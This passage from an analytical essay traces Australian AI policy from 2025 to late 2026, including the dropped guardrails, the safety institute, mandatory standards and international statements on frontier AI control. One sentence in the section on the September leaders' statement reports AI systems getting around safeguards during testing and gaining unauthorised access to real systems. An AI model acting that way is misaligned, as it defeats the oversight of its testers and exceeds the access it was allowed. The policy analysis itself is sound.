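Husic went much further in June 2026, in an interview with the television programme Four Corners. ABC News quoted him as saying "We've done a 180-degree turn", from recognising the risk to "a hands-off approach". He said the government had "blinked in the face of Donald Trump". Trump and Elon Musk were already attacking Australia's social media laws, and Husic said ministers "just figured we'd duck that fight".

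Tim Ayres, who succeeded Husic as industry minister, told the programme that the change had nothing to do with the Trump administration. He cited the government's ban on social media for under-16s as proof that it would regulate large technology companies. He argued that AI was changing too fast for a dedicated law, and was "yet to be persuaded" that an act written in 2026 would be adequate even a year later.

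Husic was the responsible minister when the pause began, so he was well placed to know why. But he was no longer a minister when the government dropped the proposal, and he was defending his own policy. Ayres had an obvious interest in denying that Washington had influenced the decision. His example, the social media ban, only partly supports him, because Parliament passed it in November 2024, before Trump took office, though the government brought it into force a year later despite American criticism. The government's earlier retreat on the news levy, after Trump threatened tariffs, makes Husic's account more believable, but no published document confirms it.

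If Husic is right, the government signed a text that Washington disliked and within weeks backed away from a law that would have bound American companies. That would fit the view that it signed partly because it gave up so little by signing.

### Existing laws and a safety institute

The government published its replacement policy, the National AI Plan, on 2 December 2025. The plan aims to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The government chose to rely on laws that already applied to AI rather than a dedicated AI act. These include laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, online safety and workplace safety. In its April 2026 response to the Senate inquiry, the government called these laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks.

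Husic's phrase "hands-off" was an exaggeration. The government was still planning a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for preventing a range of online harms. It had also promised to restrict access to apps that create fake nude images, and it had refused to let AI developers train on Australian creative work without permission. But it had dropped the general duties that Husic wanted for high-risk AI.

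Relying on existing laws has practical problems. The legal scholars Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) pointed out in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that AI systems can act with some independence and that it is often hard to tell why they did something, which makes it difficult to decide who is liable for the harm they cause. Australian courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. The former human rights commissioner Ed Santow told ABC News that the privacy law the government counted among its protections was "dangerously out of date".

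Bello y Villarino and Fraser wrote only that the start of Trump's presidency "coincided" with the end of the guardrails. The new approach also had support within Australia. The Productivity Commission favoured relying on existing laws, and Husic himself had listed amending them as an option in 2024.

The plan's main new safety measure was an Australian AI safety institute. The government gave it $29.8 million over four years, followed by $7.9 million a year. It advises ministers and regulators but has no power to regulate companies. In March 2026 it was still recruiting staff. The institute is the clearest case of Australia acting on the summits' safety agenda, but the Paris statement contains no request for one.

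Bello y Villarino and Fraser also noted that Japan and South Korea, which had signed the Paris statement, now had AI laws. The UK, which had not signed, was "in a similar place to Australia", with a technical institute but no comprehensive law. Whether a government signed the statement was therefore a poor predictor of how it would regulate AI at home.

### Albanese's mandatory standards

Australian policy changed again on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Albanese announced Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". A new Office of AI in his department would design them in consultation with industry and trading partners, according to *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*, the law firm Corrs' guide to the speech.

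Corrs advised its clients that the standards were not a revival of Husic's guardrails. Both address safety, but Husic concentrated on high-risk settings, whereas Albanese's framework also covers energy, copyright, jobs and national security. *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026), an AAP report in The Queenslander, reported that by November the government was promising that the standards would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and maintain security controls throughout development. The government planned to introduce the legislation in early 2027.

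Within eighteen months of the Paris summit, the government had gone from planning binding rules to relying on existing laws and back again. This hardly looks like a settled policy that the signature could have expressed. The last change also complicates Husic's explanation, because Trump was still president when Albanese announced it. Fear of Washington may have mattered in 2025, but it did not stop the government from proposing binding rules by mid-2026.

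Albanese's argument for the standards also focused more on dependence on other countries than the government's comments on the Paris statement had. He warned against "subcontracting our sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". Corrs gave American export controls as an example of the risk, since they can determine whether people outside the United States can use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. If Washington restricted a model that Australian hospitals or banks relied on, Australia could do little about it.

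### Agreements with Britain and Canada

Australia's cooperation with the UK on AI safety grew after Paris. In *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, Charlton and Ayres announced a memorandum of understanding between the two governments, which Charlton and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed in Australia. They probably signed it in the summer of 2025–26, because the National AI Plan had already been published and Australia was still setting up its safety institute.

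Under the memorandum, the Australian institute and Britain's AI Security Institute share information on what new AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how best to test them. They also jointly research how to measure and manage those risks. Both governments support the international network of safety institutes they helped found, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

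Charlton signed a similar memorandum with Canada at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and the two governments then formalised it in a joint statement. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources described plans to exchange staff and develop methods for testing AI systems from design through to use. Australia made much the same agreement with the UK as with Canada, although Canada had signed the Paris statement and the UK had not. Ayres called the British agreement collaboration with "our closest partners".

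### The India summit

Australia, the US and the UK all endorsed the declaration of the next summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) quotes an Indian official release that lists all three countries, along with China and Russia, as endorsers. Three more countries joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

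The New Delhi text was no more demanding than the Paris one. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes it as a non-binding agreement based on "inclusive, human-centric AI development". The declaration's seven themes include wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted AI, and training for workers.

The American signature makes the split in Paris look less like a lasting division over international AI statements. Trump was president both times, and his officials had reportedly objected to the language of inclusivity in Paris. They may have found the Indian wording easier to accept, since one of its seven themes is "resilient, efficient and innovative" AI, whereas the Paris statement had sustainability in its title. Washington may also have wanted to please India. Australia's two allies had not signed the Paris statement, but they joined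 Australia in signing this fairly similar one.

Before the India summit, Charlton said he would promote inclusive AI and sustainable AI infrastructure, and he planned to speak about giving workers more of a voice, according to Daily Excelsior's *Australia's Andrew Charlton to attend AI Impact Summit in India*. He also planned to meet his American and British counterparts.

### The call for control of frontier AI

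Albanese took a much clearer position in September 2026, when he joined a leaders' statement issued just before the UN General Assembly in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is about the most advanced systems, which the leaders said "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It contains three requests:

- companies should have transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks;
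- governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing;
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

On 21 September, the text carried the names of 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Canada, Germany, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Neither the US nor the UK was on the list, although other countries could still add their names.

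This was a larger step away from American policy than the Paris signature. The September text called for mandatory testing of models before release, which the Paris statement did not mention. Trump had recently rejected a cautious approach, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026). Albanese also wanted the US and China to agree on a global AI pact similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

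Albanese gave some of his reasons publicly. He planned to tell a meeting in New York that "middle powers must accept their responsibility to play a stronger role", AAP reported in The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026). He was also campaigning for an Australian seat on the UN Security Council in 2029 and 2030, and cited the country's work on AI risks in support of the bid. These reasons are not evidence of why Australia signed in February 2025, because the September leaders were responding to recent cases in which AI systems had got around safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

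On 9 November 2026 France launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a separate text from the 2025 statement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Australia, the US and the UK are not on that list, though the text was open to later endorsements.

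The signatories of the Paris Call promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive findings. Albanese had supported a similar approach seven weeks earlier, so Australia's absence probably doesn't reflect a policy disagreement. Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the September statement also did not sign. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits several earlier efforts, including the company commitments made at Seoul and the September statement, but does not mention the 2025 Paris statement, even though France had hosted that summit too.

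### Supply chains and South-East Asia

In mid-November 2026 Australia worked with the United States on one part of AI policy while promoting its own rules on another. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration, a US-led agreement to protect the supply chains AI depends on, many of which China dominates. Ten countries signed, including the UK, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). A spokesperson for Albanese said the aim was to secure the technologies and supply chains Australia relied on.

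The next day, at a summit in Manila, Albanese announced a digital cooperation package with ASEAN, the association of eleven South-East Asian countries. The package would reduce barriers to digital trade, develop AI safety standards and help train a digital workforce, though he gave few details of how it would work or who would pay for it. He told the other leaders that "humans must remain in control of AI". AAP covered the two announcements in one story, but the supply-chain commitments were part of the San Francisco Declaration, not the ASEAN package.

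On 24 November, Albanese and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed a joint statement on developing AI and shaping its governance. Albanese said it committed them to keeping the technology "under human control", according to Xinhua's *Australia, Singapore to deepen cooperation on AI, essential supplies* (2026). It was much smaller than the regional compact Opatha and Hogeveen had proposed, but it involved two of the countries they had in mind.

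Australia could evidently support American aims on supply chains while calling for safety rules that the US did not want. The UK's record is also mixed, as it signed with Australia in New Delhi and San Francisco but not in Paris or New York. The governments decided on each text separately, and their choices in Paris did not determine their later ones.

### The statement's other priorities

Australia's later conduct matches the Paris statement unevenly. It did most on international cooperation, where agreements are quick to make and usually bind nobody.

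| Priority in the Paris statement | What Australia did by November 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Dropped the guardrails, set up a safety institute and announced mandatory standards | Standards not yet law |
| Work | Began talks with employers and unions | No new national AI law for workplaces |
| Sustainability | Published expectations for data centres, then announced mandatory conditions | Conditions not yet law |
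| International cooperation | Made agreements with the UK, Canada and Singapore, and joined the New Delhi and September statements | Mostly political commitments |

Albanese asked the employment minister to consult employers, workers and unions about AI, to help create good jobs rather than replace them. Corrs saw little pressure for new national laws, because a government monitoring report in July 2026 had found no evidence of broad upheaval in the labour market. The state of New South Wales had gone further by making businesses responsible for ensuring that digital systems, including AI, do not endanger workers' health and safety.

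The plans on sustainability were more ambitious. In March 2026 the government published non-binding expectations for large data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Under the July proposals, data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, pay the full cost of their connection and use as little water as possible. Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed key parts of the plan, including a requirement for data centres to underwrite new renewable power.

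These conditions would do more for sustainability than anything in the Paris statement, but the reasons for them seem to be domestic. According to Corrs, they were meant to stop data centre growth from raising electricity prices. American companies were expanding quickly in Australia, and Microsoft had announced a $25 billion investment there in April. Industry sources told Four Corners that Anthropic hoped eventually to add 20 gigawatts of computing capacity, which the former chief scientist Alan Finkel said would require Australia to generate about 60 per cent more electricity. The prospect of such demand gave the government reason to set energy rules whether or not it had signed the Paris statement.
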